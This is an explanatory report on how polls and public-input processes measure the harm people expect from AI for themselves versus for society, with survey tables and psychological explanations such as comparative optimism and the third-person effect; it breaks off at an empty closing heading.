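# What public input on AI measures about personal and collective harm

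## Public input on AI and the two kinds of harm it asks about

A public input process is any organised way of collecting the public's views on artificial intelligence (AI) to inform the people who govern or build it. Governments run these processes when they plan laws and services, and some AI companies run their own. Opinion polls are the most familiar kind. Other processes bring people together to study the subject and write advice. Some use a website where people can propose rules and vote on each other's proposals.

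Many of the questions concern harm from AI, which people may expect for themselves or for others. A *personal risk judgment* is a person's estimate of how AI will harm them, and a *societal risk judgment* is their estimate of how it will harm society or the country as a whole. The *personal-societal gap* is the difference between the harm people expect for society and the harm they expect for themselves. A labour minister who assumes that public worry about AI is fear of redundancy will probably fund retraining, but that won't help people who feel safe at work and are worried about elections or other people's children.

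### Polls, assemblies and online exercises

In a poll, researchers put fixed questions to a sample of people and publish the percentages. The overall percentage for an answer is the *topline*, usually the figure that newspapers and ministers see. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), a review from the Centre for the Governance of AI, reports that academics, polling firms, consultancies, think tanks and governments all run polls on AI. The review is written for AI developers, campaign groups, policymakers and the media, which suggests that these groups use the results. In a typical example, Carnegie California (2025), a think tank's West Coast office, surveyed 1,601 adults in the state through the polling firm YouGov.

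Headline survey figures can mislead, apart from any question about what respondents meant. Dreksler and colleagues cite a British survey in which 28% of adults saw more risks than benefits in AI and 14% saw more benefits than risks. A reader who saw only those two figures would conclude that pessimists outnumber optimists two to one, and would miss the 43% who thought the risks and benefits were equal.

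A *citizens' assembly* is a group of people chosen by lot who hear evidence, deliberate and write recommendations for whoever commissioned it. A *deliberative poll* also begins with a random sample, but its members answer a questionnaire instead of writing recommendations. They then read a briefing, discuss it in groups and answer the questionnaire again, so the organisers can measure how their answers changed. Public bodies already take advice from citizens' panels on other subjects. The European Commission's *Commission welcomes European Citizens' Panel recommendations on Democratic Resilience*, for example, records one that ended with its third session. Some advocates want citizen deliberation at the centre of AI policy. The campaign Citizens' Track on AI would build community assemblies and global citizen deliberation into international AI governance, and the political theorist Hélène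 Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, argues for a worldwide assembly, independent of AI laboratories and national governments.

A *collective input exercise* is an online process in which many people propose, rate or vote on statements about how AI should behave. The AI company Anthropic used one in its Collective Constitutional AI project to draft rules for a language model. Governments have adapted the format to ask what the state should do, as California did in 2026 with Engaged California. That programme had earlier collected more than 2,500 comments and 3,977 votes from people affected by the Los Angeles fires.

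For the AI exercise, any resident could create a profile, describe their experience of AI at work, give their thoughts on the economy and suggest action for government, according to the California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom launches Engaged California statewide for the first time* (2026). Engaged California's *Impact of AI on work* (2026) states that the questionnaire was open from 7 May to 2 July. Small group discussions followed, with participants chosen by lottery from people who had volunteered. Government Technology reported that staff use a large language model, the type of AI system behind chatbots, to help categorise and synthesise the comments. An executive order of May 2026 directs state departments to incorporate the findings "to the extent practicable", which gives the departments considerable discretion.

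### What a single answer can contain

Someone who tells a pollster that AI worries her may be predicting how it will affect her own life or society. Usually she is doing some of both, so her answer also depends on how much weight she gives her own fate relative to everyone else's. If the question is about a law, she is also making a policy choice, which depends partly on whether she thinks the law would work and whether she trusts the people who would enforce it.

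In *California wants to hear from you*, the California Office of Data and Innovation asked residents to describe, in a single request, "how you see AI impacting your work and the economy" and what government should do about it. The governor's office reported in *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026) that three themes drew the strongest support: holding AI companies accountable for harm, protecting people and the environment from AI's demand for resources, and setting rules on where and how people can use AI safely. All three are policy choices, and a resident could have backed the first after losing work to AI or after reading about someone else who had.

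A rough formula helps to keep the parts separate. Let *p* be the harm a person expects for herself and *s* the harm she expects for society, each on a scale from 0 to 10. Let *w*, between 0 and 1, be the weight she gives to her own fate. Her overall concern *C* is then

*C* = *w* × *p* + (1 − *w*) × *s*

The averaging has some basis in political science, although real people do not carry out this calculation. Dreksler and colleagues describe a view they credit to the political scientist John Zaller, that people answer a survey question by averaging the considerations salient to them at that moment. If so, a person's *w* need not be fixed. Asking people about their own health can sway their answers on health policy, and asking about their own jobs could presumably sway their answers on AI.

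The formula also separates believing that AI will harm society (a high *s*) from caring about society (a low *w*), which commentators on polls easily confuse. An investor in AI companies may expect the technology to put millions out of work and not mind much, while someone who cares a great deal about other people may expect AI to cure their illnesses. A poll finding that most people think AI will harm the country measures their expectations. Concluding from it that they care about society requires an assumption that the poll did not test.

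Policy choices need separate treatment because they may not follow from the forecasts. In *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?*, O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues (2022) surveyed 3,524 US adults in April and May 2021 about AI in general and six uses of it, including medical diagnosis, predictive policing and weapons. They measured how much people expected AI to benefit themselves and society, and separately measured support for using AI and for governing it. In their statistical model, expected benefit drove support for use but not for governance. The model assumes that expectations shape support and never the reverse. The survey also predates ChatGPT, so the finding may not hold for today's public. If it does, strong support for regulating AI is poor evidence that people expect AI to harm them or anyone else in particular.

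### Pocketbook and sociotropic motives

A person has a *pocketbook motive* when she supports a policy because of its expected effect on her own income or job, and a *sociotropic motive* when her reason is its expected effect on the country or other people.

Both terms come from research on elections. In 1971 Gerald Kramer showed that economic conditions affect how Americans vote, but not whether voters were reacting to their own finances or to the nation's. In *Economic Discontent and Political Behavior* (1979), Kinder and Kiewiet studied individual voters and found that judgments about the national economy had influenced voting for Congress between 1956 and 1976, while personal grievances such as recent unemployment hardly had. Their *Sociotropic Politics* (1981) contrasted voters who respond to their own finances with those who respond to the nation's economy, whom they called "sociotropic",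 a word they took from the psychologist Paul Meehl.

A sociotropic motive need not be selfless, though many later scholars read the term that way. Kiewiet himself warned against that reading in *No Man is an Island* (2011), written with Michael Lewis-Beck. Voters may favour whatever they think will further the public interest because, as members of the public, they expect to benefit too. Lockerbie (2006), in *Economics and Politics*, describes several ways this can happen. People who cannot see how a policy affects them may use national news as evidence about their own prospects, and some goods, such as low inflation, come to everybody or to nobody. The same holds for AI. A dentist whose job is safe may still dread mass unemployment because people without wages put off going to the dentist. Her motive is sociotropic as this literature uses the word, even though it partly concerns her own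 income.

A different process can make a personal forecast look like a societal one. *Social projection* means judging how others are doing by how you are doing yourself. Robbins and Krueger (2005) pooled earlier studies in *Social Projection to Ingroups and Outgroups* and found that people project more strongly onto groups they belong to than onto other groups. Krueger (2002) describes it as well established that projection makes people's judgments about others more accurate, because most people resemble most other people in most respects. But it misleads people whose own position is unusual, and exposure to AI probably differs a good deal between a call centre and a building site.

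### Three people who say AI is bad

Suppose a pollster asks three people whether AI is good or bad, and all three say bad. The first is a translator who expects to lose her job to AI but thinks the rest of the country will mostly cope. The second is the dentist from the example above, who feels secure but fears for others. The third works in a call centre, expects AI to take over much of his work, and assumes everyone is in his position. With invented numbers, the formula gives all three the same level of concern.

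| Person | Harm expected for self (*p*) | Harm expected for society (*s*) | Weight on self (*w*) | Concern (*C*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translator | 8 | 3 | 0.8 | 7 |
| Dentist | 1 | 9 | 0.25 | 7 |
| Call-centre worker | 7 | 7 | any value | 7 |

The topline is 100% "bad", which hides the differences between the three people. To see them, the pollster needs to ask two questions that differ only in who is harmed, such as "How much will AI harm you?" and "How much will AI harm the country?" The translator would answer 8 and 3, the dentist 1 and 9, and the call-centre worker 7 and 7.

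The personal and collective versions of a question have to match in every other respect. Lockerbie points out that in older election surveys, the personal questions were about income and didn't mention government, while most of the national ones were about how well the government or the parties were handling the economy. Unsurprisingly, the national answers predicted votes better. The 1992 American National Election Study included two almost identical questions, one on whether the federal government's economic policies had made the respondent better off and one on whether they had made the nation's economy better. Answers to the two correlated only weakly (*r* = 0.31), so people were not simply giving the same judgment twice. Both predicted votes and opinions of the candidates about equally well. This was one pair of questions in one election year, and Lockerbie is cautious about the result,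 but it suggests that part of the earlier evidence for sociotropic voting (voting based on the national economy rather than one's own finances) came from the wording.

Even a well-matched pair doesn't show why the call-centre worker answered 7 for the country. He may be projecting, or he may have read the employment forecasts and reached that number independently. It would help to ask many respondents how much AI will harm one particular group, such as nurses. If people in threatened jobs give higher estimates for nurses than people in safe jobs do, projection is a likely reason, although people in threatened jobs may also know more about AI. The worker's motive is harder to determine. When *p* and *s* are equal, *w* drops out of the formula, so the researcher cannot infer from any forecast he gives how he weighs himself against others. The researcher needs to offer him a choice in which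 his interests and other people's conflict, such as a tax that would pay to retrain nurses and do nothing for call centres.

### Samples and split ballots

How well a topline describes the public depends on how the pollster found the respondents. A *probability sample* is drawn at random, with every person in the population having a known chance of selection, so the pollster can state a margin of error. For 1,000 people and an answer near 50%, the usual 95% margin is 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1000), or about 3 percentage points either way.

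An *opt-in panel* is a pool that anyone may join, often for small payments. Pollsters correct for this self-selection by setting quotas (for women or people over 65, for example) or by giving some answers more weight than others. Most research on AI attitudes relies on samples that are not random. Of 112 studies in a database that Dreksler and colleagues analysed, 18% used probability samples, 39% used quotas or adjustments, and 43% used neither. Their review also cites a Pew Research Center finding that between 4% and 7% of respondents in online opt-in polls give bogus answers that lean positive. Quotas on age and region do not correct for every difference. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues caution that people in their quota sample may differ from other Americans in their comfort with technology, and people who are comfortable with technology may well feel safer from AI.

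In a *split-ballot experiment*, random halves of a survey sample get different wordings of one question. Because the split is random, a difference between the halves that is too large to be luck must come from the wording. With 500 people in each half, that means a difference of more than roughly 6 percentage points. The method also works on an opt-in panel, at least for the people in the panel, so a survey can reliably estimate a wording effect even when its topline percentages are unreliable.

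A pollster could study the personal-societal gap with a split ballot, asking half the respondents about "you" and the other half about "the country". This would measure the average gap but not any individual's, because no respondent would answer both questions. The averages would again hide cases like the translator and the dentist. *Sociotropic Politics* had a related problem with a 1972 election survey. The survey's designers had divided the interview into two forms to fit in more questions, so Kinder and Kiewiet could not combine answers from different halves of the sample in one analysis. Asking everyone both questions avoids this problem, but people like to appear consistent and may fit their second answer to their first.

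## Polls that ask about harm to oneself and harm to society

In 2025 and 2026, several American pollsters each asked about AI's harm to the respondent and to society in the same survey. In every survey, more people saw harm to society than to themselves, but the largest difference was three times the smallest.

The Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, asked the most closely matched pair of questions. In *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) asked whether AI's impact over the next 20 years would be positive or negative, first for society and then for the respondent, with the same answer options both times. In *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) at the University of Wisconsin–Madison asked how risky and how beneficial AI would be for society, for the average American and for the respondent. In October 2026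 the polling firm Ipsos asked Americans whether AI is good or bad, and ABC News reported the results in *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026). YouGov asked about the effects AI has already had.

In the table, quotation marks enclose the pollsters' exact words, and the gap is in percentage points.

| Source | Dates | Sample | Question and answer counted | Society | Oneself | Gap |
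|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gottfried and colleagues | 17–23 February 2026 | 5,119 adults, probability panel | "the impact of artificial intelligence (AI) on society over the next 20 years" / "on you, personally": somewhat or very negative | 40% | 31% | 9 |
| Eom and colleagues | 7–16 October 2025 | 2,519 adults, web panel described as nationally representative | "How risky do you think artificial intelligence will be for" "society" / "you personally": top two of five answers | 48.6% | 24.1% | 24.5 |
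| ABC News | 9–13 October 2026 | 2,545 adults, probability panel | Whether AI is good or bad for society / for the respondent personally: bad | 57% | 49% | 8 |
| YouGov | 18 February–1 March 2026 | 2,177 adult citizens, opt-in panel | Whether AI has had positive or negative effects on society / on the respondent's own life: negative | 43% | 26% | 17 |

None of these gaps is likely to be due to chance. ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos (2026) asked only half the sample some of the October poll's questions, with a margin of error of 2.8 points. But a difference of 8 points would be too large to be due to chance even between two separate halves.

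Non-response is a bigger worry. Of the people Pew tried to recruit for its panel over the years, 12% responded, 74% of those agreed to join, 40% of the joiners were still active in February 2026, and 87% of the active members it invited took this survey. Multiplied together, these rates give a cumulative response rate of about 3%. People who stay on a survey panel for years may well feel differently about technology from people who never reply. This probably distorts the percentages for each question more than the gap between them, because the same respondents answered both.

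In the ABC poll, 57% called AI bad for society, compared with 40% in the Pew survey. The gap between that share and the share who called AI bad for themselves was similar in both, at 8 and 9 points. Much of the difference in pessimism about society probably comes from the answer options. In the ABC poll, 99% of respondents chose "good" or "bad", whereas 31% of Pew's respondents chose "equally positive and negative".

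The two polls differ in which answers account for the gap between expected harm to society and to oneself. In Pew's results, the gap is almost entirely in the strongest answer, with 20% expecting a very negative impact on society and 12% on themselves. The shares expecting a somewhat negative impact were 20% and 19%. ABC News reported that 17% called AI extremely bad for society and 15% extremely bad for themselves, so most of that gap came from milder answers. Pew's respondents were also less certain about their own lives, with 19% unsure about the impact on themselves and 13% about the impact on society. Excluding unsure responses raises the negative shares to 46% for society and 38% for oneself, which narrows the gap by only about a point.

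YouGov's gap may be wider partly because its question asked about effects so far. Nearly the same share saw a positive effect on society (29%) as on their own lives (30%), but 44% gave neither a positive nor a negative answer about their own lives, compared with 28% about society. People who have barely used AI have little to report about its effect on themselves, but they may still have read about deepfakes.

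The gap also appears with some other technologies. YouGov found a larger one for social media, which 53% thought had harmed society and 30% thought had harmed their own lives. For the internet, 72% saw a positive effect on themselves and 65% saw one on society, but for computers, more people saw a positive effect on society (77%) than on themselves (72%).

### Risk, benefit and the average American

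A question about whether AI is good or bad overall leaves respondents to weigh the harms against the benefits themselves. Eom and colleagues asked about risk and benefit separately. Similar shares of respondents expected AI to be highly beneficial for society (25.5%), the average American (22.7%) and themselves (25.3%), but 48.6% expected high risk for society, compared with 34.7% for the average American and 24.1% for themselves.

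When all five answers are scored from 1 to 5, instead of counting only the top two, the average risk rating was 3.51 for society and 2.81 for oneself, and the average benefit rating was 3.00 for society and 2.91 for oneself. The gap between society and oneself is therefore about seven times as large for risk as for benefit. The small benefit gap comes from the bottom of the scale, where 31.5% expected little or no benefit for themselves and 25% expected little or none for society.

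This helps explain the other polls. If people expect about as much benefit for themselves as for society but less risk, they should view their own prospects more favourably overall than society's. In the Pew survey, 23% expected a positive impact on themselves and 16% on society. The ABC figures for "good" were 50% and 42%.

Eom and colleagues report in their summary that 48.6% of Americans see AI as "very or extremely risky" for society, but the top two answers in their table are labelled "mostly risky" (28.7%) and "very risky" (19.9%), which add up to the same 48.6%. The table for generative AI (systems that produce text, images or music) does use "very" and "extremely", so the labels may have been mixed up in either the summary or the first table.

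If respondents saw "mostly" and "very", only 19.9% called AI very risky for society and 10.2% for themselves. There is a gap on either reading, but the headline result becomes much milder. The summary also wrongly gives the share of Republicans who see at least some benefit for society as 84.2%, while the figures in the table add up to 75.6%, so the tables are the safer source.

The question about the average American is unusual, and it splits the gap between perceived risk to society and to oneself into two parts. The share seeing high risk is 13.9 points lower for the average American than for society, and another 10.6 points lower for oneself. More than half of the gap is therefore between two questions that do not mention the respondent. A person worried about elections might reasonably call AI a high risk to society but a moderate one to the average American, since a damaged election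 harms a country but may not change anyone's daily life.

Only the remaining 10.6 points are a gap between the risk respondents saw for themselves and the risk they saw for other people. Psychologists call rating oneself as less at risk than the average person *comparative optimism*. If everyone judged accurately, the average risk that a representative sample reported for themselves would match the average risk they reported for the average American. The averages were 2.81 for themselves and 3.21 for the average American, so respondents either underrated their own risk or overrated other people's.

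For generative AI, the gap between society and oneself was split more evenly, with 40.3% seeing high risk for society, 32% for the average American and about 23% for themselves. Pew, ABC and YouGov reported figures only for society and self, so readers cannot tell how much of the gap in those polls comes from people thinking they are safer than others and how much comes from harms to institutions.

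### How many people give two different answers

Two percentages for a whole sample reveal little about individuals. The ABC figures, 57% for harm to society and 49% for harm to oneself, could come from a country where 49% think AI is bad for both and another 8% think it is bad only for society. They could also come from a country where 51% think it is bad only for society, 43% only for themselves and 6% for both. Nobody in the first country would resemble the translator from the earlier example, who feared mainly for herself, but 43% of people in the second would.

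Choosing between these pictures requires comparing each person's two answers. *Study Report*, by Travis M. for the website Clearer Thinking, makes this comparison for 403 Americans recruited online in October 2025. Participants rated their concern about AI's effects on their own lives and on society before reading about any particular danger. High concern (one of the top two answers) was more common about society (55%) than about their own lives (35%).

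Of the 403 participants, 43% were more concerned for society than for themselves, 54% gave the same answer for both, and 2.4% (about 10 people) were more concerned for themselves.

The differences were mostly small. Participants rated society an average of 0.52 steps higher than themselves. Fewer than half rated society higher, so those who did must have rated it about one and a quarter steps higher on average.

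The pattern is good evidence that many people hold two distinct judgments, because careless answers should push people in both directions, and here 43% moved one way and 2.4% the other. People do answer questions about AI somewhat inconsistently. In the surveys behind the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 1,089 Americans forecast AI's effect on the country twice, about four months apart, and their two answers correlated at 0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement.

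The 54% who gave equal answers are harder to interpret. Because there were only a few answers to choose from, someone slightly more worried about society than about themselves may have picked the same option twice, and some people may have wanted to look consistent. The participants were also a small group of paid volunteers, so the exact shares may not hold for the whole country. They reported how concerned they were, which is not quite the same as predicting what will happen.

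### Age, party, income and use of AI

Pew published both sets of answers for many groups, and the gap in expected harm turns up in all of them.

| Group | Negative for society | Negative for oneself | Positive for society | Positive for oneself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ages 18–29 | 48% | 37% | 14% | 20% |
| Ages 30–49 | 39% | 30% | 17% | 26% |
| Ages 50–64 | 38% | 28% | 18% | 24% |
| Ages 65 and over | 35% | 28% | 15% | 17% |
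| Republicans and leaners | 37% | 29% | 19% | 25% |
| Democrats and leaners | 43% | 33% | 14% | 21% |
| Lower income | 40% | 32% | 14% | 17% |
| Middle income | 42% | 32% | 16% | 22% |
| Upper income | 33% | 24% | 23% | 34% |

In the table, the gap between negative answers about society and negative answers about oneself stays between 7 and 11 points, though the share of negative answers varies much more. The youngest adults are the most pessimistic about both society and themselves. Asian adults, who are not in the table, had the narrowest gap, with 24% negative about society and 20% about themselves. They were also the only racial or ethnic group in which more people expected AI to help them than to harm them. The survey represents only Asian adults who speak English.

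The positive answers vary more with income. Upper-income adults were 11 points more likely to expect a positive impact on themselves than on society, while lower-income adults were only 3 points more likely. Upper-income adults may be right that they stand to gain more. Lower-income adults were also less sure, and 27% of them could not say how AI would affect them.

ABC News reported a similar pattern by party. Among Democrats, 63% called AI bad for society and 55% called it bad for themselves, compared with 58% and 49% of independents. Among Republicans, 51% called AI good for society and 47% called it bad, but 57% called it good for themselves.

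Pew did not break its forecasts down by chatbot use. The nearest figures come from the Annenberg Public Policy Center, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, which asked 1,320 adults in June and July 2026 how AI would affect the United States over the next ten years. Among people who had not used AI in the past month, 54% expected a negative impact. The share was 40% among light users and 29% among heavy users.

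In the February–March survey, 46% of non-users and 47% of light users had been pessimistic, compared with 34% of heavy users. The firmer finding is that heavy users are less pessimistic. It doesn't show that using AI reassures people, because people who dislike AI may avoid using it.

Young adults use chatbots far more than older adults do (66% of those under 30 and 23% of those 65 and over, in the Pew survey), yet they are more pessimistic about AI's effect on society. Since heavy users tend to be more optimistic, an analyst who looks at only age or only use could easily misread both. Annenberg asked no matching general question about the respondent's own life, so the size of the gap between personal and societal views among heavy users and non-users is unknown. Its one personal question, about losing work to AI, showed little difference between the two groups, with 26% of non-users and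 31% of heavy users worried.

All these figures on harm are American. In Britain, King's College London surveyed 2,000 people and found that 27% thought AI would improve their lives, 28% thought it was positive for the UK and 24% thought it was positive for humanity. Between a quarter and a third answered "don't know" to each statement. The three percentages are close to one another, as in the Wisconsin results on benefit, but they don't show whether people in Britain also expect less harm to themselves than to their country.

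### Forecasts of harm and views on policy

Measuring how many people expect AI to harm them and how many expect it to harm society does not establish whether either expectation leads people to want regulation. In the Pew survey, 63% of adults said AI was advancing too quickly, while 40% expected it to harm society and 31% expected it to harm them. At least 23% of adults must therefore have thought AI was moving too fast without predicting a negative impact on society. Some of them may expect equal amounts of good and bad and want time to reduce the bad, and others may not know what will happen and dislike being rushed.

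Annenberg's summer results show the same pattern. Non-users were 25 points more likely than heavy users to expect AI to have a negative impact on the country, but only 8 points more likely to say government had done too little to regulate it (71% to 63%). The parties differed more on regulation than on expected impact. Democrats were 5 points more likely than Republicans to expect a negative impact (41% to 36%), but 22 points more likely to say government had done too little (80% to 58%).

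These comparisons fit the finding by O'Shaughnessy and colleagues that expected benefit drove support for using AI but not for governing it. However, they only compare groups, and the link could be stronger among individuals. Even a strong link would not show what motivates people, since the 43% of Clearer Thinking's participants who worried more about society may still care most about their own jobs when they vote.

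People may also want stricter rules because they distrust companies, which they can do without forecasting any harm. In the Pew survey, 65% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans had little or no confidence that US companies would develop and use AI responsibly.

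## Psychological studies of why people see more risk for others

Decades before pollsters asked about AI, psychologists were finding that people see more risk for others than for themselves. Their explanations differ on whether this is a mistake. People may be too hopeful about their own lives, or they may think others are easier to fool. They may learn about AI from news that changes their view of the country but not of their own future. They may also be right that others face more risk.

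### Four explanations for the gap

In *Unrealistic optimism about future life events* (1980), the psychologist Neil Weinstein described comparative optimism, the tendency to rate oneself as safer than the average person. He asked 258 college students how their chances of experiencing 42 events compared with their classmates' chances. On average, the students rated their own chances as higher for good events, such as owning a home, and lower for bad ones. If the same tendency explains the AI polls, people should expect AI to bring them less harm and more benefit than it brings the average person.

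People seem to be more optimistic about dangers they think they can control. The COVID-19 study *Comparative Optimism, Self-Superiority, Egocentric Impact Perception and Health Information Seeking* had more than 8,600 participants, who thought they could do a lot to avoid infection but little to make it milder. They rated their own prospects as better than average on both, by 0.80 standard deviations for infection and 0.35 for severity. With AI, people might feel safer from scams, which they expect to spot, than from a recession.

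The *third-person effect* is the belief that media or technology influences others more than oneself, and the actions people take because of it. The sociologist W. Phillips Davison introduced it in 1983 in *The Third-Person Effect in Communication*. In a passage quoted in Monck's *The Third Person Effect*, Davison suggested that a message may have its whole effect through people who expect others to react to it. For example, a voter might support a ban on deepfakes (realistic AI forgeries of real people) because she thinks they would fool her neighbours but not her. This explanation predicts that people will see more risk for others than for themselves from harms that work by persuasion, and that those who see a large effect on others will be more supportive of restrictions. It does little to explain why people would see a higher risk of unemployment for others.

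One reason people see more risk for others may be that they reason differently about themselves. *Behind the third-person effect* (McLeod, Detenber and Eveland) found that people assume more media exposure means more effect on others, but use a more complicated, conditional model when they judge the effect on themselves.

In 1984 Tom Tyler and Fay Lomax Cook proposed that media reports mainly change people's judgments about how common or important a problem is in society, and have little effect on their judgments of their own risk. Their three studies supported this *impersonal impact hypothesis*. For AI, the hypothesis implies that a year of heavy news coverage would widen the gap between the two judgments, because people would revise their forecast for the country but not for themselves.

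The gap between how people rate the risk to themselves and to society may also be accurate. Some harms damage shared institutions such as elections, and others fall hard on a few people. If AI put 5% of workers out of a job, most workers would be right to think their own jobs were safe, and they could still reasonably call the result terrible for the country. If this were the whole explanation, people would rate the risk to society above their own, but they would not, on average, rate themselves as safer than the average person.

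### The averaging test

Psychologists look for bias with some simple arithmetic. Suppose a country has *N* people, and *r*₁ is the first person's true risk, *r*₂ the second person's, and so on. The average person's risk is

*R* = (*r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *r*ₙ) / *N*, where *n* = *N*

If everyone judged risk accurately, people would give different estimates of their own risk but the same estimate of the average person's. In a random sample, the average of the personal estimates should match that shared estimate, apart from sampling error.

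*Judged Terror Risk and Proximity to the World Trade Center* (Fischhoff, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2003) reports a survey of 973 Americans in November 2001. Respondents estimated the probability, from 0% to 100%, that each of eight events, including being hurt in a terror attack and catching flu, would happen to them within a year. They then did the same for the "average American". On average, people saw less risk for themselves.

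No such arithmetic connects *R* to the risk for society. Harm to an institution may barely affect the average citizen, so people who judge both risks accurately could rate the risk for society far higher than the risk for the average person. People may also misjudge the risk for society, but comparing the average ratings cannot show whether they do.

The Wisconsin poll by Eom and colleagues allows the test for AI. The table counts its answers on risk in three ways.

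| How the answers are counted | Oneself | Average American | Society | Oneself to average American | Average American to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top two of five answers | 24.1% | 34.7% | 48.6% | 10.6 points | 13.9 points |
| Top three of five answers | 58.5% | 76.9% | 85.6% | 18.4 points | 8.7 points |
| Average score, 1 to 5 | 2.81 | 3.21 | 3.51 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

Only the difference between people's ratings of risk to themselves and to the average American can indicate bias. That difference makes up 43% of the gap between oneself and society when the top two answers count as high risk, 68% when "somewhat risky" counts too, and 57% by average score. The figures vary because many respondents put themselves near the bottom of the scale, which a count of high-risk answers doesn't capture. About 41.5% thought AI would be mostly or entirely free of risk for them, compared with 23.1%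 for the average American and 14.4% for society.

The test should use average scores, because the shares of people above a cut-off can differ even if everyone is accurate. If half of Americans faced a very high risk and half faced none, 50% would report high risk for themselves, but everyone could correctly rate the average American's risk as middling. The difference of 0.40 points is far more than chance would produce in a sample of 2,519. For generative AI, the averages were 2.79 for oneself, 3.13 for the average American and 3.33 for society. The difference between oneself and the average American, which could indicate bias, was again the larger part of the gap, at 0.34 of 0.54 points.

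The test assumes a representative sample, but people on a web panel may actually be safer from AI than other Americans. It also treats the five answers as evenly spaced, although the gap between "mostly not" and "somewhat" may differ from the gap between "mostly" and "very".

### How accurate people can fail the test

Even with a representative sample, a failed test does not prove that people are too optimistic, because unbiased people can produce the same pattern for statistical reasons. Harris and Hahn (2011) showed this in *Unrealistic optimism about future life events*, a critique with the same title as Weinstein's paper.

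Harris, de Molière and colleagues (2017), in *Unrealistic comparative optimism*, use lung cancer, which about 6% of people in the UK develop, to show how accurate answers can look like optimism. Suppose everyone knew their own future and compared their risk with the average person's, on a scale from −3 (much lower) to +3 (much higher). The 6% who will get cancer would circle +3, and the other 94% would circle −1, for slightly lower. The average would be 0.06 × 3 + 0.94 × (−1) = −0.76, which a psychologist would usually read as optimism. For the average to be zero, the 6% would have to circle a number near +16.

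The Wisconsin scale has the same weakness. Suppose, as an invented example, that AI will ruin 5% of Americans and not harm the rest, and that everyone knows which group they are in. The 5% rate their own risk as 5 and the others rate theirs as 1, for an average of 1.2. If everyone rates AI as "mostly not risky" (2) for the average American, who has a 5% chance of ruin, the difference is 0.8 points. That is twice the real difference, even though nobody has misjudged the risk.

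People who overestimate a danger can also look optimistic. Suppose they believe AI will harm 20% of people when it will really harm 5%, and each person has one clue to their own fate, such as the kind of job they do. The clue is bad for 80% of the people AI will harm and 20% of the rest. Most people therefore have a good clue and correctly lower their own estimate. The average personal estimate is about 16%, more than three times the true risk, but they look optimistic on the averaging test because 16% is below the 20% they give the average person.

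This requires people to know something that sets them apart from the average, and many do know how secure their job is. They also know a lot about their relatives and friends. Poland Insight's *AI Won't Replace Me* found that Poles expected AI to harm other people rather than themselves or those close to them, and that they saw more risk for more distant groups. What people know about themselves and those close to them may partly explain this.

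Good events help separate optimism from these statistical effects. An optimist should rate her chance of any good event above average. If the statistical explanation is right, people should rate their chance of a rare good event below average, because most can tell that it is unlikely to happen to them. Kruger (not the Krueger of the projection studies) reached a similar prediction from psychology. On his account, people comparing themselves with the average person think mostly about their own chances, so they rate themselves below average for any rare event, good or bad. Harris and colleagues found no optimism in five studies that controlled for the statistical problems.

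In the Wisconsin poll, the average benefit rating was 2.91 for oneself and 2.95 for the average American. People who were optimistic about their own prospects should have rated their own benefit higher. In *Invulnerability bias in perceptions of artificial intelligence's future impact on employment*, Barrera Jimenez, Arroyo Barriguete and colleagues (2025) distinguish the belief that AI will affect other people's jobs more than one's own from the belief that its effect on one's own job will be more favourable. People who expect AI to affect them little should rate both their risk and their benefit low, while those who expect it to work out well for them should rate their risk low and their benefit high. The Wisconsin averages fall between these patterns, so the respondents may have been a mixture of the two.

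The rare-harm explanation doesn't fit the poll perfectly either, because respondents rated the risk to the average American slightly above the middle of the scale, and most people would rate a remote danger lower. But "how risky" combines likelihood with severity, so some respondents may have meant a small chance of something dreadful.

### Deepfakes, ChatGPT and AI misinformation

Vogler, Rauchfleisch and de Seta (2025) tested the third-person effect on AI-generated deepfakes in *Support for deepfake regulation*. In September 2023, they surveyed 1,361 people from an online panel in French- and German-speaking Switzerland. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, the statements that deepfakes influence "my own opinion" and that they influence the opinion of the Swiss population in general. The average rating was 3.53 for their own opinion and 4.70 for the population's, a difference of 0.77 standard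 deviations.

The belief that deepfakes influence others was only weakly linked to support for regulating them. Among people who were alike on the survey's other measures, those one standard deviation higher on that belief were 0.07 standard deviations higher on support (β = 0.07). Support was more strongly linked to perceived risk to the media (β = 0.27) and the economy (β = 0.25), and about as weakly linked to perceived risk to oneself (β = 0.08). Perceived risk to politics had no measurable link to support.

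The figure of 0.07 probably understates the link, because the statistical model held perceived risks constant and people who thought deepfakes influenced others also saw more risk. A one-point increase in presumed influence on others went with 0.31 points more perceived risk to the media and 0.37 more to the economy. Including the support associated with those increases adds about 0.20 points to the direct 0.07. This calculation assumes that people form a view about influence before they form one about risk, which a survey taken at a single moment cannot confirm.

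*I see a double-edged sword* (Chung, Kim and colleagues, 2025), a national survey of 1,004 Americans, found that the difference between self and others also appears for the benefits of ChatGPT, which people expected to be greater for themselves. Comparative optimism predicts this pattern, but the Wisconsin averages did not show it. People choose to use ChatGPT, which may make its benefits feel more like a personal achievement than those of AI in general.

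Participants also thought they could use ChatGPT more critically, ethically and efficiently than others could. This perceived gap depended on how much they believed they knew about ChatGPT, but not on how much they actually knew. If they were accurately reporting superior skill, actual knowledge should have mattered too, so this is fairly good evidence of overconfidence. People who saw themselves as much more capable than others were less likely to support government regulation and more likely to support teaching people to use the tool. Under the usual account of the third-person effect, they should have been more supportive of regulation. Perhaps people who trust their own skill think others can learn it.

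*We Are Equally Vulnerable?* (Fu and Li, 2026) reports a different result for AI-generated misinformation. In its 726 questionnaires, respondents recognised that they too were easily influenced by it. This counts against the idea that people feel immune, though they may still think others are more easily influenced. Respondents who saw larger effects on themselves and on others were more inclined to take corrective action, but no more inclined to support restrictions.

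The gap people see between themselves and others is a poor guide to what they want governments to do. The link between presumed influence and support for rules is weak in the Swiss data, negative for perceived skill with ChatGPT, and absent for AI misinformation.

### News reports and personal risk

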